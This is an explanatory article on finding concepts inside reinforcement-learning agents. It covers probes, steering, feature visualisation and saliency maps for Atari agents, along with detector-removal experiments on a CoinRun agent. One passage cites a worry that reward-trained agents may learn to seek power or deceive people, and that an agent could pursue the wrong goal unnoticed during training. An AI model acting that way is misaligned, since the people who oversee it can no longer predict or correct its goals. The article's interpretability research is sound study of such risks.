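# Finding high-level concepts inside reinforcement-learning agents

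## What counts as a concept inside an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes in response, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Such agents play chess above human level, run through platform games such as CoinRun, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares.

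A reinforcement-learning agent learns its strategy, which is stored in the weights of a neural network, so reading the code or watching the score rise reveals little about it. Interpretability researchers examine the network itself, and those who work on concept-based interpretability look inside it for things a person would have words for, such as a coin, a threat to the queen, or an intention to push a box to the left.

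### The agent and its network

An agent's policy is the part that turns what it observes into a choice of action. For a state *s* it gives each possible action *a* a probability, π(*a* | *s*). The value function is the agent's estimate of the future reward it can expect from the present situation. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as an expected sum:

V(*s*) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from *s* and following the policy.

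The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner.

Some agents also have a model of their environment. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 chapter on kinds of algorithms from the teaching course Spinning Up, defines a model as a function that predicts how the state will change and what reward will follow. An agent can use a model to try out options before acting. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, does this by pairing a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game and uses the network to judge them. Model-free methods don't use a model and instead focus on "discovering optimal policies by trial-and-error learning",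 according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

This distinction describes how engineers build and train an agent, but it doesn't determine what the finished network contains. A model-free agent has no component designed to predict the future, yet training may have produced weights that partly perform this function. Much of the research on plans inside agents tests whether this has happened.

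The network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical design. The chess position enters as a stack of 8×8 grids, one marking the player's own knights, another the opponent's pawns, and so on. Each of the 20 main layers then outputs 256 further grids, called channels. One filter produces each channel, computing the number at every square from the 3×3 neighbourhood around it. The number at one square of one channel is an activation, and a layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 of them. Because each filter covers such a small area at a time, information about a bishop at one end of a long diagonal needs several layers to reach the other end. After the last main layer, one output stage (the policy head) computes the move probabilities and another (the value head) computes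 the expected result of the game.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that is smaller and has a memory. The agent has three layers, each with 32 channels laid over the 8×8 board, so at any moment each layer holds 32 numbers for each square. It carries activations over from one move to the next and runs three rounds of internal computation before every move.

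We can treat a list of activations as a point in space. For example, 32 activations give a point in a 32-dimensional space, and a second list of 32 numbers can give a direction in that space. Most of the methods below depend on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction.

### Two definitions of a concept

For McGrath and colleagues, a concept is any user-defined function that takes the network's input, a chess position, and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a continuous score, such as how freely one side's pieces can move relative to the other's. Many come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by combining separate hand-written scores. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves,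 for forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

This definition does not refer to AlphaZero, so the same function gives the same answer for a given board, whoever is playing. Such concepts are quick to compute over hundreds of thousands of positions, but not all of them are objective. Stockfish's score for "threats" combines a fact (which pieces are under attack) with a judgment about how much each attack matters. If a researcher cannot recover that score from AlphaZero's activations, the network may not compute threats, or it may weigh them differently from Stockfish.

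Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether their agent had intentions about the board, so they defined concepts by what the agent goes on to do. "Box Push Direction" assigns every square one of five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER. A square gets LEFT if the next box the agent pushes off it will go left, and NEVER if the agent will push no box off it for the rest of the episode (one attempt at a level). A second concept, "Agent Approach Direction", records in the same way the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. Because the labels depend on later moves, the researchers let the agent play to the end, then went back and labelled each square at each earlier step.

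If a box could go to either of two targets, one agent might push it left and another might push it right. A function of the board alone, like the bishop-pair one, would return the same value for both agents, while Box Push Direction gives them different labels on an identical board. When neither the puzzle nor the agent involves chance, the board and the agent's memory together determine everything that follows, so even Box Push Direction is a function of what goes into the network. But nobody can write that function down in advance, which is why it bears on plans. Much of it may still be guessable from the board alone, since there are often few sensible ways to push a box, and a researcher has to allow for that before concluding that the agent has an intention.

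### From visual patterns to plans

Some concepts are more abstract than others. Visual patterns such as edges, patches of colour and textures are the closest to the raw input. Objects are more abstract. A coin in CoinRun is the same object wherever it appears on the screen and whatever the background, so a network that represents coins has to ignore many differences in pixels. Strategic properties in chess, such as king safety or mobility, have no fixed appearance. They depend on relations among pieces and often on possible future moves.

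A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions tend towards across many situations, and it can't be seen in any single frame. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that pursues the coin behaves the same during training as one that pursues the end of the level.

A plan is a sequence of intended future actions that the agent represents internally. Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. An agent could form plans but fail the other two conditions, for instance if its network predicted its future moves but the prediction had no effect on them.

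In *200 COP in MI*, a post on open research problems, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests dividing a network, at least mentally, into sensory, analytic and motor parts. The sensory part turns pixels into features such as a ball's position and velocity, the analytic part works out what to do, and the motor part converts the result into an action. Nanda adds that real layers are messier and that one layer may do some of each. Still, the division suggests roughly where to look for goals and plans, which, if they exist, should be somewhere in the analytic part.

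They are also what safety researchers most want to find. Nanda asks whether agents model their environment or are just "a big bundle of learned heuristics", and expects that systems trained to find creative ways of getting reward are particularly likely to become dangerous, for example by learning to seek power or deceive people as a means to something else. A more specific worry is that an agent could stay competent in new surroundings while pursuing the wrong goal. Behaviour in training cannot expose that error if the right and wrong goals lead to the same actions there, as they do in CoinRun, but a reliable way of reading goals off the network might. The interest in goals is older than neural networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces it to philosophers and economists who observed that assigning goals to an agent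 helps to predict and explain what it does. This can help whether or not the goal is stored inside the agent, which is the question interpretability researchers ask.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. They leave the network itself unchanged, run it on thousands of inputs, and record the activations *z* at one layer together with the correct value of the concept. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

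score = *w* · *z* + *b*

comes as close as possible to that value. (The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) For a yes-or-no concept, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a probability. For a concept with several classes, each class *k* gets its own vector *w*ₖ, and the class with the highest score wins. The vector *w* is the concept vector, the direction that stands for the concept.

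Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then not show that the network represents the concept. Bush and colleagues used probes that take the 32 activations at a single square as input and choose among five classes, which requires 160 weights. McGrath and colleagues, who had 16,384 activations per layer, added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

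Attribution divides a network's output among the inputs or activations that produced it. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a rough estimate of that activation's share. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual activations, so that the shares add up exactly to the difference in output between the two ends. A saliency map shows the shares drawn over the input image. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, points out that gradients describe only small changes and that later computation may cancel an effect that looks large.

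Ablation removes a component's contribution. A researcher sets a channel to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much the network's output changes. A large change shows that the output depended on the channel, though it doesn't show what information the channel carried.

Activation patching is better suited to that question because the replacement comes from another input. For example, two Sokoban boards might be identical except for a wall that blocks the short route on the second. A researcher runs the agent on the first board and stores its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites a few activations with the stored ones. If the agent now heads for the blocked route, the copied activations contained the information that the route was open. *200 COP in MI* recommends starting with pairs like this, where nearly identical inputs lead to importantly different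 actions, because the comparison then excludes everything the two boards share.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the network runs:

*z*′ = *z* + α*w*

Here α sets the strength. Bush and colleagues took *w* directly from their probe. In the basic version, they added it once (α = 1) at the square whose label they wanted to change. Researchers can also make a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one kind of input from those for another. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which discusses language models, steering is one of the most direct ways to find out whether a feature causes behaviour or only accompanies it.

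A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has just three activations, *z* = (1, 0, 2), and a probe for "a box will move left" has learned *w* = (1, −1, 2) and *b* = −6. The score is

1×1 + 0×(−1) + 2×2 − 6 = −1,

and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so the probe's answer is "probably not". Now add *w* once. The activations become (2, −1, 4), and the score becomes

2×1 + (−1)×(−1) + 4×2 − 6 = 5,

a probability above 0.99.

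Adding *w* always raises the score by *w* · *w*, here 6, whatever the network does with its activations, so the jump from −1 to 5 is no evidence of anything. The test is whether the agent then behaves as if the box were going to move left. Adding *w* also makes the middle activation −1, a value that never occurs in normal running in a network like AlphaZero, where each layer sets negative results to zero. McGrath and colleagues warn that an intervention on the internals may push the network so far from its usual states that the later layers produce nonsense.

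### Four separate claims

Researchers can mean quite different things when they report finding a concept inside an agent. Suppose a probe uses an agent's activations to predict whether the agent will push a certain box to the left, and is correct on 95 of 100 new boards.

In the weakest sense, an agent has a concept if a simple model can decode it from the agent's internal state. Information that can be decoded this way may still have no effect on behavior. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may encode the texture of the walls so cleanly that a linear decoder can read it, even if the texture makes no difference to where the rat goes. In chess, concepts also often occur together, so a probe for "the queen can be captured" might be tracking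 something that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues concede that a high score on new positions cannot show which of the two the probe is tracking.

Saying that an agent uses a concept is a stronger claim than saying that its activations carry information about it. The philosopher Harding made this distinction explicit for language models in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's criteria: the activations must carry information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Evidence of use comes mainly from interventions, such as ablation, patching and steering. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak, that of gradients as moderate, and that of ablation and patching as strong. The resulting change in behaviour must also match the concept, because damage to almost any part of a network makes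 an agent play worse. For example, an agent steered towards "left" should push the box left and otherwise play sensibly.

We can know that an agent uses a concept without knowing how. A claim about the mechanism specifies which channels compute the concept from the input, through which steps, and how later layers turn it into a move. Researchers call such a set of connections a circuit, and Zhang and colleagues count it as faithful if disabling everything outside it preserves the network's output. Biology has a similar gap between knowing that something is used and knowing how. Baker and colleagues cite the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to small moving dark spots and controls the snap at prey. Scientists have known its role for decades but still dispute exactly what it represents and in what format.

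A researcher who has really found an agent's goal or plan should also be able to predict what the agent will do on levels unlike those it trained on, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in a new place. In the training levels the coin is always at the end, so a probe trained only on those levels could score perfectly while tracking the end of the level instead of the coin. Researchers can make good predictions without knowing the circuit, and knowing it doesn't guarantee good predictions, since they find circuits by studying one behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, and a different set can give a different circuit.

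## What do pictures of single neurons show?

Probing requires a researcher to name a concept first. A picture of what a unit responds to might reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for. Researchers made such pictures for image classifiers before they tried them on agents. Feature visualisation makes or selects inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron, channel or direction, so it describes the unit in general, whereas a saliency map covers only one decision.

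### Building an image from noise

In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights and leaves the images alone. Gradient-based feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If *x* is the image and *f*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit, the aim, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) puts it, is to find

*x*\* = arg max *f*(*x*),

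the image with the highest activation. No formula gives the answer directly, so the researcher starts from random noise, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*.

Here η is the step size. The researcher repeats the step up to a chosen number of times. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, so different starting noise can produce a different picture.

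The outcome is easy to predict for a filter in the first layer, which computes a weighted sum of a small patch of pixels, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*. The gradient of that sum is *w*, so every step adds some of *w* to the patch until the noise becomes a picture of the filter's weights. Deeper in the network, the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers and changes as the image changes. Researchers usually add constraints to keep the result readable. A common one is jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels between steps and so favours patterns that still activate the neuron when they move.

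The method gives recognisable pictures for networks trained to classify photographs. A unit for the class "feather" may yield an image full of feathers. The method failed on a CoinRun agent, a convolutional network without memory that sees one 64×64 colour image at a time and had trained for about 2 billion steps. The pictures for the agent's first layer were comparable to those for a classifier, but those for later layers were only shapeless clouds of colour.

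The agent's developers tried many ways to fix the method, but none made the pictures noticeably better. They increased and decreased the jitter. Because the pictures tended towards extreme colours such as pure red or cyan, the developers penalised strong first-layer activations, which shrank the brightly coloured area but did not otherwise help. They changed the objective, for example to matching the direction of a layer's response to a reference image, and maximised combinations of channels as well as single ones. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites (the small images that stand for objects), added noise to its screens, and experimented briefly with adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it.

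The developers' explanation is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. The game draws its objects from a small stock of sprites, so a network can recognise a buzzsaw by the arrangement of a few pixels. This shortcut works on the game's screens, but gradient ascent searches through all possible images, most of which look nothing like the game, and there the shortcut can respond to almost anything. The explanation fits the good first-layer pictures. It is harder to reconcile with the retrained agent, since random sprites should have made fixed pixel patterns less useful. The developers reply that simple shortcuts could still solve the modified game, which may be true but makes the explanation difficult to test.

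Earlier results on Atari games were mixed. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released the Atari Zoo, a collection of agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games. The agents take four successive greyscale frames as input, so the researchers started from four frames of noise. They compared DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, with Rainbow, an extended version that predicts a distribution of rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, the picture for one Rainbow output appeared to show the submarine's position and the seabed, while the pictures for the DQN outputs were unreadable. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, one of three Rainbow neurons seemed to capture the lanes. The first-layer pictures for both agents looked like edge detectors.

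Some of these interpretations were supported when checked. The picture for one Rainbow neuron contained objects that blink between frames, and on real screens the neuron responded most when the submarine was blinking because it was about to explode from lack of oxygen. The researchers could not interpret the pictures for other neurons. They also adjusted some settings by hand to improve the images, so the results partly reflect their idea of a good picture.

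Even a clear picture may mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue that if a picture explains how a network processes photographs of cats, the picture and the photographs should activate similar units. They measured how similarly a classifier processes two photographs of the same class, which sets an upper limit, and compared this with photographs of different classes and with synthetic pictures. The network processed the synthetic pictures largely along different paths from natural images. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful, but their results show that a recognisable picture can come from a state the network rarely enters in normal use.

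### Choosing real observations instead

An alternative is to search the screens an agent has actually seen. A tool in the Atari Zoo runs these screens through the agent's network, finds those to which a filter responds most strongly, and cuts out the patch that produced each response. While watching a video of activations, Such and colleagues had noticed a neuron in the third layer of one Seaquest agent that seemed to follow the submarine. They used the tool to confirm that submarines activated it most. In a Rainbow agent, they also found a first-layer filter that always responded most strongly at one fixed place on the screen, perhaps as a reference point for later layers.

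The CoinRun developers applied this approach to the layers where gradient ascent had failed. They sampled a few thousand observations and grouped the channels with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a sum of a few parts. For each resulting direction, they displayed the patches that activated it most strongly. Many directions were now easy to label, including those for coins, buzzsaws, and the left and right ends of platforms. Other labels were still uncertain, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and one that ends in a question mark.

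These patches don't show where on the screen a feature responds, which matters in CoinRun. The agent always appears in the centre, and the game shows its speed in two small squares in the top left corner, so a single channel can respond to unrelated things in different places. For each screen position, the developers found the observation that most activated the feature there, then combined the patches from that position into one large image. The image for the coin feature was mostly blank on the left, where coins never appear. But it had white squares in the top left corner, because the feature also responded strongly when the agent was running right at full speed. Someone who had seen only the best patches would have thought the feature detected only coins.

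The NMF directions in the CoinRun agent mostly lay close to single channels, and the developers had tried gradient ascent on such directions too. Gradient ascent produced clouds where real observations produced readable pictures, so the clouds were a failure of the method and not evidence that the channels lacked meaning. Single channels are sometimes interpretable in other agents as well, and researchers have since labelled many channels of a Sokoban agent by hand. But Such and colleagues found no counterpart to the submarine neuron in Atari agents trained by evolutionary algorithms, which mutate the weights at random and keep what works, and activity in those agents seemed more spread out. A researcher therefore has to decide separately whether to examine a channel or a direction across several, and which method to use.

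Things that occur together in the game also occur together in patches from real observations, a weakness that synthetic images are meant to avoid. For example, every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall. If the patches that activate a feature most strongly all contain a coin near a wall, they can't show which of the two it responds to. These patches also leave out weaker responses, and a unit may influence the agent at moderate activations.

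### Saliency maps for Atari agents

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied an agent's decisions rather than its individual units. They blurred the screen one spot at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. Blurring the ball in Pong mainly reduces the policy's information about where the ball is. A grey square would also remove information, but it would add edges and a new colour to the screen.

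Let *I* be the screen, *A* a blurred copy of it, and *M* a mask with values near 1 at the chosen spot that fade towards 0 around it. The altered screen is

*I*′ = *I* × (1 − *M*) + *A* × *M*,

calculated pixel by pixel. The saliency of the spot is

*S* = ½ ‖*u*(*I*) − *u*(*I*′)‖²,

where *u* lists the raw scores that the policy gives to the possible actions, before a final function (softmax) converts them into probabilities. The double bars mean: square the change in each score and add up the results. On an 80×80 screen, with a spot at every fifth pixel in each direction, one map takes 256 blurred screens. The researchers made a second map in the same way from the value function.

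This formula can give a high value to a part of the image that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose three actions have scores (2, 1, 0), which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blurring the ball changes the scores to (1, 1, 0), so the first action's probability drops to 0.42, and *S* = ½ × 1² = 0.5. Blurring a corner changes the original scores to (3, 2, 1). Every score rises by 1, so the probabilities don't change, but *S* = ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5. The map would show the corner as three times as important as the ball.

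Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to explain agents that played better than humans. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, its own paddle was salient but the ball was barely salient. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, good agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The tunnel's location became salient to the value function quite suddenly and stayed salient until the agent finished the tunnel.

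The maps also helped the researchers find faults. A weak Ms. Pac-Man agent showed no saliency on the ghosts it was supposed to avoid, so the researchers inspected the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

The researchers tested the method on deliberately flawed agents. They added "hint pixels" to the screen that revealed an expert agent's move, and trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints. Control agents received random hints. Both sets played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their play, but the maps of the first set showed saliency on the hints. Among 31 students who watched a Breakout agent of each kind, the share who thought the flawed agent had the more robust strategy fell from 48.4% to 25.8% after they saw the maps. The experiment shows that the maps can reveal a cue that is known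 to matter. It doesn't test the interpretations of Pong and Breakout play, for which no one knew the right answer beforehand.

### Changing the game to test an explanation

Such readings were common but rarely tested. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

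Atrey and colleagues proposed that each explanation should state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They then changed the state of the game. Blurring produces screens that the game would never show, and the network's response to such screens may mean little. Moving the bricks in Breakout produces a screen that the game could show, with the tunnel in a new place. The researchers made these changes in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games, and repeated their tests with three kinds of saliency map.

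If the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient wherever it was. Shifting the bricks to the left weakened the tunnel's saliency, and shifting them to the right increased it. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not restore the original pattern. These results count more against the explanation that the agent aims at tunnels than against the saliency map. An agent that had learned something about gaps in one part of the wall would produce the same results, and the map could be a correct measure of its sensitivity.

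In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers replaced the score with random numbers, reset it to zero every few steps, froze it, or made it count down. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course in every version. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one of the values was statistically significant. The saliency map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with it could ruin the agent's play, but the map didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would do harm.

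A third explanation was that the agent had learned to spot nearby danger, because enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient on the maps as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found at most a weak relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had no significant effect on the saliency of any of the five, so observers had mostly imagined the pattern.

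### Checking the maps against random networks

A map might also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot explain what the network learned.

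Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values became unrelated to the original almost at once. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the input, so the bird's shape appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that visual inspection alone is a poor way to tell whether a map depends on the network.

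Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the weight test to DQN agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 screens from each. Most of the five methods they compared passed. But the maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles made no real difference. Measuring only the chosen action's score, instead of all the scores, made the maps depend much more on the weights.

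Huber and colleagues also started from fully obscured screens and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time, to see how fast the agent's original output returned. No method was best in every case, and the ranking depended on whether they hid pixels with black or with random colours. In two of the games, when they used random colours and measured the agent's preference for one action over the others, randomly drawn maps did slightly better than every real method.

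Part of the difficulty is that a DQN output combines two quantities, how good the situation is and how much better one action is than the rest. The SARFA method compares action probabilities, so it ignores a change that raises all the outputs together. It did best on the preference between actions when the researchers matched its way of hiding pixels to the one used in the test. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the displayed score, which is a good indicator of how the game is going but perhaps of little use in choosing a move. The other methods' maps regularly marked it.

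### From a map to a prediction

The best evidence for saliency in agents comes from using it to predict behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each object's pixels and averaged it over 50 screens. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO, two algorithms that train the policy directly. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. During training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly their entire score, while the A2C and PPO agents played almost as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, with a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

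QR-DQN agents scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents in the normal game, so the scores alone did not reveal this weakness. The difference in saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing the maps. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents most often went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference.

These results are good evidence that the agents relied on the bricks or used one ball more than the other, but weaker evidence that an agent had the concept of a brick. A network that represented bricks as objects, whatever their colour, should have coped with the colour change, yet the agents with the most saliency on the bricks were the ones that failed. Beylier and colleagues also chose the list of objects themselves, so their totals could not reveal a category of the agent's own that grouped things differently.

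No one has an independent record of what a trained agent computes, so an attribution map can't be checked against one. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, are working towards a partial substitute. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games. A researcher can compute which byte of memory accounts for a pixel and compare the answer with the known workings of the machine. This can expose a bad attribution method, although a method that explains the console correctly might still fail on a learned network.

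Even a perfect saliency map would not show which of the more abstract concepts an agent uses, because it can only highlight things on the screen. A highlighted coin doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, and a highlighted Sokoban box doesn't show which way the agent will push it.

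## Can game objects be found inside the network?

To overcome the limits of maps drawn over the screen, researchers applied attribution to a hidden layer of the CoinRun agent's network, where a channel may already represent a kind of object. They then removed individual object detectors from the network to test whether the agent relied on them.

### Attribution to a hidden layer

The CoinRun agent passes each screen through five convolutional layers and then fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The last layer outputs nine numbers for the policy and one for the value function. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step. The value function is therefore roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, reduced slightly for delay.

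The developers adapted this design from an existing network called IMPALA to make it easier to read. They removed the connections that let information skip layers and used 5 convolutional layers instead of the 12 the original would have had. Cutting the number of layers seemed to help most. The features that identify objects were concentrated in the third convolutional layer, called 2b. With more layers, they might have been spread out and mixed with less readable features. The developers studied layer 2b because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the other layers, so their results describe only the most readable layer of a network that was itself unusually easy to read.

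To divide the value function among the activations of layer 2b, they used integrated gradients. Let *A*(*x*) be the layer's activations for the screen *x*, and let *F* be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value, so that *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)). The attribution is

*A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*(*x*)) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activations grow from a baseline of zero to their actual strength, and the developers approximated the average gradient along this path with ten points (α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1). The shares add up to *V*(*x*) − *F*(0). A positive share is good news for the agent's prospects and a negative share is bad news.

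Averaging the gradient matters when an effect levels off. Suppose the value rises by 0.1 as a coin channel's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so multiplying it by the activation would attribute none of the value to the coin. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 0.1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.05. Multiplying that average by 2 gives 0.1, the coin's full contribution.

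This produces a number for every channel at every position, far too many to look at. The developers therefore ran a few thousand screens through the network and put the attributions in a table with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each of the 32 channels. Then they applied NMF, which approximates the table *M* as a product *W* × *H*. Each row of *H* is a feature, which is a mixture of channels, and *W* gives the amount of each feature at each position. NMF accepts only non-negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows.

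With only a few features, attributions usually picked out more important objects than NMF on the activations had, because attributions reflect both what a channel responds to and whether that response affects the value. Using four features, the developers could label them "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Each feature was close to a single channel. The attribution was also concentrated in very few places. On one screen, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total.

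### Mistaken coins and buzzsaws

The developers gave each feature a colour, drew the attributions over recordings of the agent's play, and used these overlays to study the rare levels it failed. In one level, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it kept moving right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

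The researchers also searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted, and found two cases in which the network detected an object that wasn't there. In the first, it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step. In the second, it mistook the agent itself, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The researchers call these errors hallucinations. Both were too brief to affect what the agent did.

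The errors are informative because a detector responded to something that was not its object. The value rose when the coin feature responded, although there was no coin for any other part of the network to detect. The errors also fit the developers' view that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels. The buzzsaw case is harder to interpret, since a real buzzsaw was also on the screen and most of the features received both positive and negative attribution. A large part of the attribution in that frame also fell outside the NMF features, and the developers have no good explanation for this.

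### Removing a detector

If the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, it should collide with them more often once the feature is gone, and otherwise play as before. Let *v* be the feature's direction, a list of 32 numbers. The developers removed it with the matrix

P = I − *vv*ᵀ/|*v*|²,

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Applied to a list of activations *a*, it gives *a* − (*v* · *a*/|*v*|²)*v*, which is *a* without the part that points along *v*. For example, take just three activations, *a* = (3, 4, 1), and *v* = (0, 2, 0). Then *v* · *a* = 8 and |*v*|² = 4, so we subtract 2*v* = (0, 4, 0) and get (3, 0, 1). The developers built P into the weights of the next layer, so that later layers never received the feature. Since each feature was close to a single channel, this was almost the same as disconnecting that channel.

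In this way, they made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by the object it hit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
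| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures due to buzzsaws increased about 34-fold while other failures hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the agent used the feature specifically for buzzsaws. The second edit was a little less precise, because it also increased failures due to enemies moving right. But enemies can turn round, so an agent that overlooks an enemy moving left may collide with it after it turns.

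The last row shows that with the buzzsaws erased from the screen, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. If we count the original agent as 0% blind and this case as 100%, the first edit made the agent only about 39% blind. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50%, but the developers could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

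The developers had removed the connections that skip layers, so those other signals must also pass through layer 2b, in directions that the edit didn't change. Some may come from features with mixed responses, like the one the developers had labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The feature they found is therefore a buzzsaw detector that the agent uses, but it is only part of the network's representation of buzzsaws. The attribution map alone would have given an interpreter no reason to suspect the other signals.

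### When two cues always occur together

Attributions usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but not always. On one screen, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. The developers' best guess is that correlated cues caused this.

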